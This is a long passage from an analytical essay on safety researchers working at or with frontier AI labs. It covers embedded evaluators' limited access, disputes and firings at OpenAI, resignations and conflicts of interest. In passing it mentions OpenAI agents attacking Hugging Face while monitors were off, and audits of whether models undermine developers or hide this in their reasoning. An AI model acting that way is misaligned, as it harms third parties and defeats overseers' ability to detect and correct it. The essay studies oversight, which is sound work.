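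There is a sensible argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong about projects they know only secondhand, and a company will find it harder to back away from a formal statement than from a casual remark. But the rule leaves employees no good way to warn an assessor without their managers finding out. Mowshowitz also worries about a chilling effect, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers that autumn over what it said was mishandled information, in the context of work with outside evaluators.

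All three researchers objected to the pilots. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors "really get employee-level access". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

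People who had not quarrelled with OpenAI also described limits on outside assessors' access. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. She added that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

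OpenAI's replies were mostly about the value of the access and whether it might grow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. She also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

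OpenAI had several proposed standards to choose from, though nobody has agreed on one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance and 47 co-authors, which had been published by AVERI, an institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms. In October METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR's staff at Anthropic already have roughly the same access as that company's own risk assessment teams, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that such access is impractical.

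### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI was now treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026) reported both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

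Apollo had planned to assess four claims: that training had not rewarded models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests could not provoke such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that it would be detectable in their reasoning. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could study only part of the claim about training, for only one model, and could say almost nothing about internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale similarly warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

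Narrow access weakens reassuring conclusions most. A single transcript can prove that a model has tried to deceive its developers, but an evaluator has to search widely before concluding that no model has. If a lab's internal records contained three such episodes and an evaluator read a random 5% of the records, it would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95³). With 20 episodes, the chance would be about 64%. If the lab chose which 5% to share, the evaluator could not calculate these odds.

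The dispute is a stronger reason to distrust any favorable findings from the pilot than to think Apollo Research should have stayed away. Apollo's agreement lets it explain its working conditions publicly, a right it had called essential to the deal. Meinke could report from experience that the access had shrunk, whereas a group that had declined in October could only have predicted it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or labs ignored their findings.

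### Who goes in when a group says no

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, evaluating Anthropic's models and trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also helps large businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership announced in December 2025.

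The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to rule out evaluators that a frontier lab owned or governed, evaluators that had other significant business with one, and any payment that depended on the findings. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, and its demands included broad access and protection from retaliation.

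Accenture seems to fail the test about other business. Its direct funding from Anthropic does not by itself break the rule on payment, because nothing suggests the money depends on what Faculty finds. Anthropic said it would pay for now because the work was urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agreed that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

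METR covers its own costs and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A lab choosing between the two gets an evaluator that either depends on it commercially or has staff who know its employees socially. There is also a case for using both, because the nonprofits are small. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators, warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

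Anthropic's appointment of Accenture shows that a lab can find a large, willing firm within a week of promising to let evaluators in. The White House accord allows labs to appoint such a firm. Accenture did not replace METR, though, since Anthropic was already in talks with METR when it announced the Accenture partnership.

A replacement may also have less freedom to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, while those it has worked with before decide what to publish. If METR had refused, its replacement might have needed Anthropic's permission to publish. Suppose METR would find ten serious faults in a year and publish six of them, while a new evaluator would find eight and publish two. With the new evaluator, Anthropic's engineers would learn of two fewer faults and the public would learn of four fewer. Judging a replacement only by its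 technical skill would therefore understate the loss.

METR or Apollo could fairly leave OpenAI if its terms were so restrictive that they could publish no more than a consultant could, because they would then be lending the company their reputations and giving it some free expert advice. They would do more good by leaving together and explaining why, since OpenAI would find it harder to replace several respected groups at once than one that left quietly.

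Some losses would appear only over several years. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. In May, it predicted that rogue deployments would become much harder to stop. Testing that prediction requires asking the same companies the same questions again, with at least as much access to their internal models. A new evaluator could start its own series, but the only early 2026 figures it could use for comparison would be those the four companies allowed METR to publish.

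## What is lost when safety-minded people refuse jobs at labs or leave them?

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate for records that a lab's own staff can open every day. An employee who finds a fault can often fix it herself, or tell a colleague who can, without anyone writing a report. Someone who turns down a job at a lab gives up this access and the chance to fix faults directly. She also avoids helping the lab build its models, which people who advise against these jobs consider more important.

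### The case for taking a job

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied how advanced AI might threaten humanity. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to work on Claude's model spec, the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explained his choice and answered the main objections to it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He thought the work was important because somebody has to decide how AI systems should behave once they are far more capable than people, and he thought his background suited him to it. He conceded that better instructions may do little against the worst danger, since a model that tries to take over the world will probably be disobeying its spec. But a model could also do great harm by following a badly written spec too literally. The spec also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.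 Only Anthropic can train Claude on a proposal for how it should behave, although anyone can publish one.

Carlsmith had written about AI risk from outside the labs for years, and he expected to learn a great deal from the people who would have to put such ideas into practice. He considered this a reason to join a lab even if he later left.

Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, also joined Anthropic in 2025. He made a broader case for jobs at labs in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, so his authority is not a good reason to accept the argument.

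Karnofsky's case starts from competition between labs. If a safety measure makes a model much slower or more expensive, only the labs that care most about safety will use it. A measure that adds little delay or expense can spread to the others. The surest way to find out how much it adds is to run it on a leading model with real customers. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick Claude into giving dangerous help. He thinks a leading lab can also test policies that regulators later impose on everyone, attract recruits by behaving responsibly so that rivals have to do the same, and tell the world what the newest models can do.

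Responsible scaling policies did spread from one lab to others, but they only partly support Karnofsky's argument, because the idea came from ARC Evals, an outside group. Anthropic needed employees to turn the idea into rules, but not to come up with it.

Employees also influence one another. During the dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board, one participant guessed that researchers who make models more capable take the dangers more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible, and outsiders can't easily influence researchers in this way.

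### Does safety work speed the labs up?

One critic says several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier lab, and he always tells them no. He argues that labs put most of their effort into making models more capable, and he thinks none of them is on course to control the superhuman systems they are trying to build. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important alignment research, but expects labs to use whatever they learn to improve the next product. Christiano, for example, helped develop training on human ratings while working on alignment, and that method made chatbots good enough to sell. Engineers who want a more capable model can likewise use a test for a dangerous ability as a target.

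Carlsmith accepts part of this. He counts Anthropic's contribution to the race as a real harm, and he thinks the company does more good than harm overall but is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks that someone can do good inside an institution that does harm overall, so whether Anthropic does more good than harm does not settle whether he should work there. This is a good reply for someone whose work does little to make models more capable or easier to sell, but a weaker one for researchers whose methods make models both safer and more useful, which is true of much alignment research.

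The critic also objects that safety work gives labs an excuse to carry on. This is a reason against joining only if a lab with few good safety staff would slow down, or a government would make it. OpenAI provides a partial test. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Late that year, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and were better at mathematics and coding than its earlier models. A few months at one company are weak evidence, and half the safety staff remained, but the departures do not seem to have slowed OpenAI.

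Some opponents of lab jobs think the priority is to restrain the labs by law or treaty, and that this is easier from outside because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he argues that a pause mostly provides time, which someone has to use to learn how to make AI systems safe. He adds that labs can help with restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation.

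Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other people want to win the race and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace, but he thinks the result would be bad overall. He accepts that littering is wrong because the world would be better if everyone who shared that view stopped. He says AI is different because too many of the people racing have no wish to slow down, and Anthropic's rivals would be pleased if it withdrew.

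He said this in July 2025, and it is less convincing now. A year later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked for the means to slow AI development, and in September 2026 Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace. Endorsing a slowdown that may never happen is easy, so they might still have raced on if Anthropic had stopped. But for some insiders, whether to stay depends on what people at other labs think. One Anthropic researcher, who works on capabilities and considers the speed-up he causes harmful, wrote in 2025 that he would probably quit if he thought a large share of staff at other labs felt as he did. The employees who signed the 2026 request are still a small minority of the workforce at companies that include Google and Meta.

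### Who would take the job instead?

The value of taking a job depends heavily on who would get it otherwise. Suppose a researcher would reduce risk by 10 units (the numbers are invented) and the lab's next choice would reduce it by 7. She would also speed the lab up, which adds 2 units of risk. Her joining would therefore reduce risk by 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 unit. If the other candidate would reduce risk by 9 units, her joining would increase it by 1 unit, even though she is the better safety researcher.

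The 2 units must be the acceleration she would cause beyond what the other candidate would. If both would speed the lab up equally, that harm happens whoever gets the job, and her joining gains 3 units in the first case and 1 in the second. People who say "if I don't do it, someone else will" assume they would be no better than their replacements at making models more capable. The critic who advises engineers to refuse points out that this assumption is uncomfortable to rely on, since humanity's future could then depend on their not being too good at their jobs.

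These sums also leave out what she would do instead. If she could reduce risk by 4 units more at METR than whoever METR would otherwise hire, she should go to METR in all of these cases. The critic suggests METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research to people with a background in machine learning, and thinks policy work is even more urgent. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty about joining Anthropic was about what he might do elsewhere, but he did not publish his reasoning about this.

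Replacements are probably good at Anthropic, because many safety researchers want to work there. Carlsmith worried that the company already employs too much of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes the field depend heavily on one company. He joined anyway because he thought the job there suited him better than any job elsewhere. At a lab that safety researchers avoid, the next candidate is likely to be much weaker, so a good hire could make a bigger difference, but only if the lab listens to her. If it ignores most of her advice, her 10 units might shrink to 3.

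One person's calculation can also be misleading when many people are deciding at once. Suppose four candidates for a post would reduce risk by 10, 9, 8 and 3 units, and the fourth is a competent engineer who is not worried about AI. If only the best candidate refuses, 1 unit is lost. If all three worried candidates refuse, 7 units are lost, although no one refusal alone would have lost more than 1 unit. An organisation like 80,000 Hours, which advises many candidates at once, needs to consider the combined loss.

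Refusing a job that mainly makes models more capable sacrifices hardly any safety work, so it is usually a gain unless strengthening a lab such as Anthropic makes the world safer. Some people at Anthropic believe it does. Carlsmith, for example, feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without the company than with it. Anyone who takes a capabilities job for that reason is relying almost entirely on the company's future conduct, over which most employees have little control.

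### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, citing CNBC. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved some members to other groups. Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute", quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

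OpenAI does not seem to have said how much computing power the team received. Because the promise covered four years, the company could have provided very little in the first year and still claimed that it would catch up. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, and the team could not enforce it. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board until November 2023. If he and Leike could not secure resources that OpenAI had publicly announced, a new recruit should not rely much on what a lab tells her at an interview.

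The 2023 board crisis makes it harder to generalise from this case. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so for more than half of its existence the team had a leader who had tried to remove the chief executive. A safety team whose leaders are on better terms with management might do better.

Many others left at about the same time. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants for outside researchers, and only three of them still worked there by May.

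Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic, where they could continue their safety work, so the loss fell mainly on OpenAI. When Leike left, he wrote that the company should put much more effort into areas including monitoring and security. Two years later, its monitoring systems were not running on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Leike might not have prevented this if he had stayed, since he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for some time without changing their minds.

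### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of different frontier labs jointly published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures from frontier lab employees, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

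*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Researchers outside the labs had been giving similar warnings for years, but officials who suspect them of exaggerating would find it harder to suspect the people building the models. If everyone worried about AI had refused to work at these companies, hardly anyone could have signed.

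The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. In 2025 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. The letter's 1,224 signatories asked for much less, so their number does not prove him wrong.

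The letter is also weak evidence that staff can move a company against its leaders' wishes. Amodei signed it himself, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter could still help employees by showing them how many people at rival companies share their worries, which is hard to learn any other way.

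### Did Coxon's resignation bring about the September pledges?

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computationally intensive stage of building a model. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculated that Coxon's posts had been viewed 169 million times by 13 September, 28 times as often as Leike's in 2024.

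Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman quickly agreed with it. Some evidence suggests that Coxon caused this. Six people told the New York Times that staff had begun urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place (Isaac and Conger, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). That same week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Anthropic was preparing to go public, so Amodei had a strong reason to respond quickly when his own staff were siding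 with Coxon.

But the companies had been moving in this direction for months. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and that Altman said in late July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also promised, shortly before Coxon resigned, to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

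Amodei does not mention Coxon in his essay. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) summarises the two reasons he gives instead for changing his mind: AI progress had sped up since the middle of the year, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. Both reasons are believable, though a chief executive would probably not admit that a resignation had forced him to act. But the plan for embedded evaluators already specified desks, badges, company computers and access to staff, and Anthropic seems unlikely to have worked all of this out in four days.

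Coxon did not get what he asked for, either. He thought slowing the race might require agreements between labs or a temporary industry-wide ban on some kinds of capability work. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let evaluators in, and it made slowing down depend on agreement with other companies and governments.

Coxon therefore probably affected the timing of the pledges and how many people noticed them much more than their content. On thezvi, Mowshowitz called him the tipping point in a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice a view they had kept to themselves once they see others voicing it. The messages inside Anthropic fit this description. One employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another wrote approvingly that he "took the group chat public".

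Coxon's resignation was also partly due to other people's ties with labs. He said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he quit within days. METR could write that report because OpenAI had given it access. If METR had refused to work with OpenAI, Coxon might have stayed longer.

Robinson's resignation cannot have caused the September pledges because it came at the end of the month or later. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft safety or on preventing nuclear meltdowns, and he wanted AI companies to draw on such people. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, catching bad behaviour earlier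 in training, and holding models back when necessary. Mint's account of the reply mentions no plan to hire safety specialists from other industries.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He also said that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk and, to his knowledge, was not an effective altruist. That made Robinson more persuasive to some colleagues than a critic from the AI safety community would have been.

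### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

That summer, staff at several AI companies had discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Safety researchers feared losing one of their best ways to catch a model misbehaving. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company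 secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for a leaker. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source, according to Balesni, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

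OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, citing its usual practice of keeping employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

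The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it hard to see why OpenAI gave it to Wang as a reason. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

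Outsiders cannot settle this. A company has good reason to worry about disappearing messages sent to someone it believes leaked its most valuable designs. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and its explanations shifted. Wiblin thought the reasons it first gave were probably pretexts. In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

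The case supports some of what Carlsmith and Karnofsky say about working at a lab. Balesni learned about a risky change in model design early enough to argue against it to the people who would decide. After dismissing him, OpenAI said it agreed that keeping models' reasoning visible requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But some of this influence did not require a job at OpenAI. Before they joined the company, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that made a similar argument, and its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

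The dismissals may also have made the remaining safety staff less useful. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. If he is right, OpenAI's evaluators will learn less from its employees than they could have in August. Someone considering a job at a lab should find out how it treats staff who disagree with it. At Anthropic, Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon without resigning first.

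### Joining in order to resign

Safety-minded people who refuse a job at a lab also give up the chance to resign from it in protest later. Coxon and Robinson got a hearing because they had worked on the models they were warning about, whereas a researcher who turns down an offer rarely makes the news.

The critic who tells engineers to refuse lab jobs doubts that the chance to blow the whistle is worth much, because labs share their most sensitive information with senior people and a newcomer may never see the worst of it. An employee can also usually blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for an unmistakable sign of danger. The record since 2024 supports only some of this argument. Leike ran a team and Coxon did not, yet Coxon had a far larger audience, probably because he quit just after the public had learned what OpenAI's agents could do. He revealed no secret and mostly reported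 what his colleagues were saying in private.

Timing like that is hard to plan, and each new resignation may attract less attention than the one before. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that leaving a lab over safety had become "something of a cliché". Someone who took a pretraining job just so she could resign would spend years making models more capable for a small chance of being heard. The option to resign is worth more to a safety researcher whose job already does more good than harm, because she does not have to do harmful work to get it.

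A safety-minded employee who resigns can no longer fix faults, argue with colleagues or help evaluators find the right records, and the lab may replace her with someone less worried. A credible threat to resign can sometimes achieve more than a resignation, because she keeps her access if the lab gives way. The threat is strongest when many employees would leave together and the lab could not easily replace them. OpenAI's staff used such a threat in November 2023 to get the directors to bring Altman back.

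## How do ties to labs compromise judgement and lend labs credibility?

When OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave in November 2023, the company was arranging a sale that would let many of them cash out shares. Some signed out of loyalty to Altman, some because the directors had explained nothing, and some presumably with the sale in mind. Outsiders can't separate these motives, and the employees may not have been able to either. Similarly, a safety researcher who decides after two years at a lab that it is more careful than she expected may have learned something true, or her shares and friendships may have changed what she notices.

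Her name can also lend the lab legitimacy without any change in what she believes.

### Equity and future pay

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. Suppose an employee holds $4 million in shares, and a bad result in her safety review would delay a model and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting that result would cost her $200,000. Even if she never thinks about the money, it can affect how long she looks for a fault or how readily she accepts an innocent explanation.

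A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues shows how taking a side can bias judgement. Pairs of people read the same documents from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted how much a judge would award, up to $100,000, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When people knew their sides before reading, plaintiffs' predictions averaged $18,555 higher than defendants'. When they learned their sides only after reading, the gap was $6,936. Much of the bias therefore came from how people took in the evidence. A researcher considering a job at a lab would benefit from writing down her view of its record, and what would make her leave, before she has an offer.

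When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he planned to accept equity. A critic argued that someone who helps decide Claude's character should first make sure he won't lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as large as leaving the race. He said he would still accept the shares for now, partly so he could donate some of the money and partly for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He also intended to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave, and to reconsider the shares later.

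One of his new colleagues, who also holds equity, said he could not remember thinking about its value when he argued for measures that would cost Anthropic money. He thought his friends, his high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more. Others replied that people often don't notice what biases them. The lawsuit experiment supports them, since its participants tried to be accurate and still favoured their own side. But the colleague may be right about which bias is larger, and refusing equity would not remove the bias that comes from his friendships.

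Carlsmith also considered what policy would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up their equity, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money would drift towards the higher-paid jobs. A lab could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. They could still lose their salaries, but a delayed model would no longer cost them millions. Now that Anthropic has listed, its staff can also reduce the conflict themselves by selling their shares once restrictions on sales lapse.

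Donations can spread conflicts of interest beyond the company. Anthropic has offered to match equity that its employees give to charity, at three-to-one on up to half of their equity for relatively early employees and one-to-one on up to a quarter for later ones. Some of this money will probably go to AI safety organisations. A nonprofit that expects a large gift from Anthropic's staff has a reason to hope the share price does not fall, even if it owns no shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* pointed out that this price depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm.

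### Friends and spouses

An employee can sell her shares more easily than she can end her friendships. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI in 2017, but the disclosure did not make it easier for him to judge the lab harshly.

Most social pressure is milder than that. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested early in Anthropic and believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. One member of the community raised this with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. Some of them said it had perhaps been the company's strategy for a while but never an explicit commitment. The group agreed this was a bit odd, and the conversation moved on without anyone being asked to keep quiet. The person who raised it later wrote that the matter was extremely important and that letting it drop had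 been a mistake.

David Sacks has raised the same suspicion about METR. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reported. That is a good answer to a charge of being paid, but Sacks was complaining about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which refusing a company's money does not remove.

Sacks is not neutral either. He is a technology investor who favours light regulation, and in October 2026 he objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic because its threshold might apply to much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). He could still be right about METR. The best test would be to give the same Anthropic records to METR and to an evaluator with no friends at the company, and see whether METR's conclusions were more favourable to Anthropic.

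### Dependence on continued access

An outside group that wants to return to a lab needs the lab to invite it back. METR and Redwood Research admitted that this affected their write-up of the Hugging Face attack. After the 2023 board crisis, one advocate wrote that the safety community had spent years avoiding useful actions in case OpenAI saw them as hostile. The advocate's job was to be a friendly face of AI safety, which made it hard to take a strong public stand even then.

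In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and their colleagues measured a similar problem among 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and checked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

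The researchers changed several things together, so the 80% is not the effect of dependence alone. METR, which covers its own costs, is less dependent on labs than a Gujarati auditor was on a client who could hire someone else. But the researchers could catch a false reading by sending someone back to measure the same chimney. Nobody can use a repeat measurement to check an estimate of the chance that a lab loses control of its models, so an evaluator who skews the estimate to please the lab is unlikely to be caught.

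### What departing OpenAI staff had to sign

Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can keep a person's judgement from the public without compromising it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

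Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. It later told them they could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current staff. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

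The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never acted on it. Former safety staff rarely criticised OpenAI before May 2024, but the company had partly bought their silence, so it was a poor reason to think well of OpenAI. Silence from former staff is more informative now, and several of them have since criticised the company loudly. But they must still keep its secrets, as Toner must, and outside evaluators also have to leave some of what they learn out of their reports.

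Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. A co-founder acknowledged this in July 2024, after the outcry over OpenAI, and said former employees were free to raise safety concerns. He described some of the earlier terms as unclear, but former employees disputed this and said theirs had explicitly banned criticism and any mention of the ban. Because severance pay is extra money offered in exchange for promises, these agreements were less coercive than OpenAI's threat to shares that people already owned, but they were equally effective at keeping criticism from the public.

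### Coming to share the lab's view

People who work at a lab may gradually adopt their colleagues' view of the world. One campaigner for a pause in AI development guessed that, at best, one in ten safety researchers who join a lab will keep their original purpose. The campaigner had looked into placing people who care about wild animals in US government agencies, and concluded that working there would change the recruits long before they could influence the agencies.

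Another member of the community replied that many people who took finance jobs to donate their salaries have kept their values, and guessed that the share was well above 10%. Neither had data. It is also easier to keep one's values in finance, because firms don't care what their traders think about charity, while labs have their own views on AI risk and need their staff to act on them.

The events of 2026 suggest that one in ten is too low, at least if keeping one's purpose means staying worried. Coxon had worked at labs for three years when he resigned, and hundreds of his former colleagues at OpenAI signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". But an employee can stay frightened of AI and still come to believe that her own company's plan is the best available response. The signatories, for instance, did not ask their own employers to slow down.

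People who already trust a lab are more likely to join it, so insiders can also think better of it than outsiders do even if working there hasn't changed their views. To measure any change, someone would have to ask the same researchers the same questions before they joined and again a few years later.

### How much does industry money bias research?

The best measurements of how sponsorship relates to findings come from medicine. In 2017 a Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh pooled comparisons of drug and medical device studies with and without sponsorship from the manufacturer. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard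 measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsorship was not assigned at random, though, so some of the difference may arise because companies prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

The gap can be far larger when a question leaves more room for judgement. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They found that 94% of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest.

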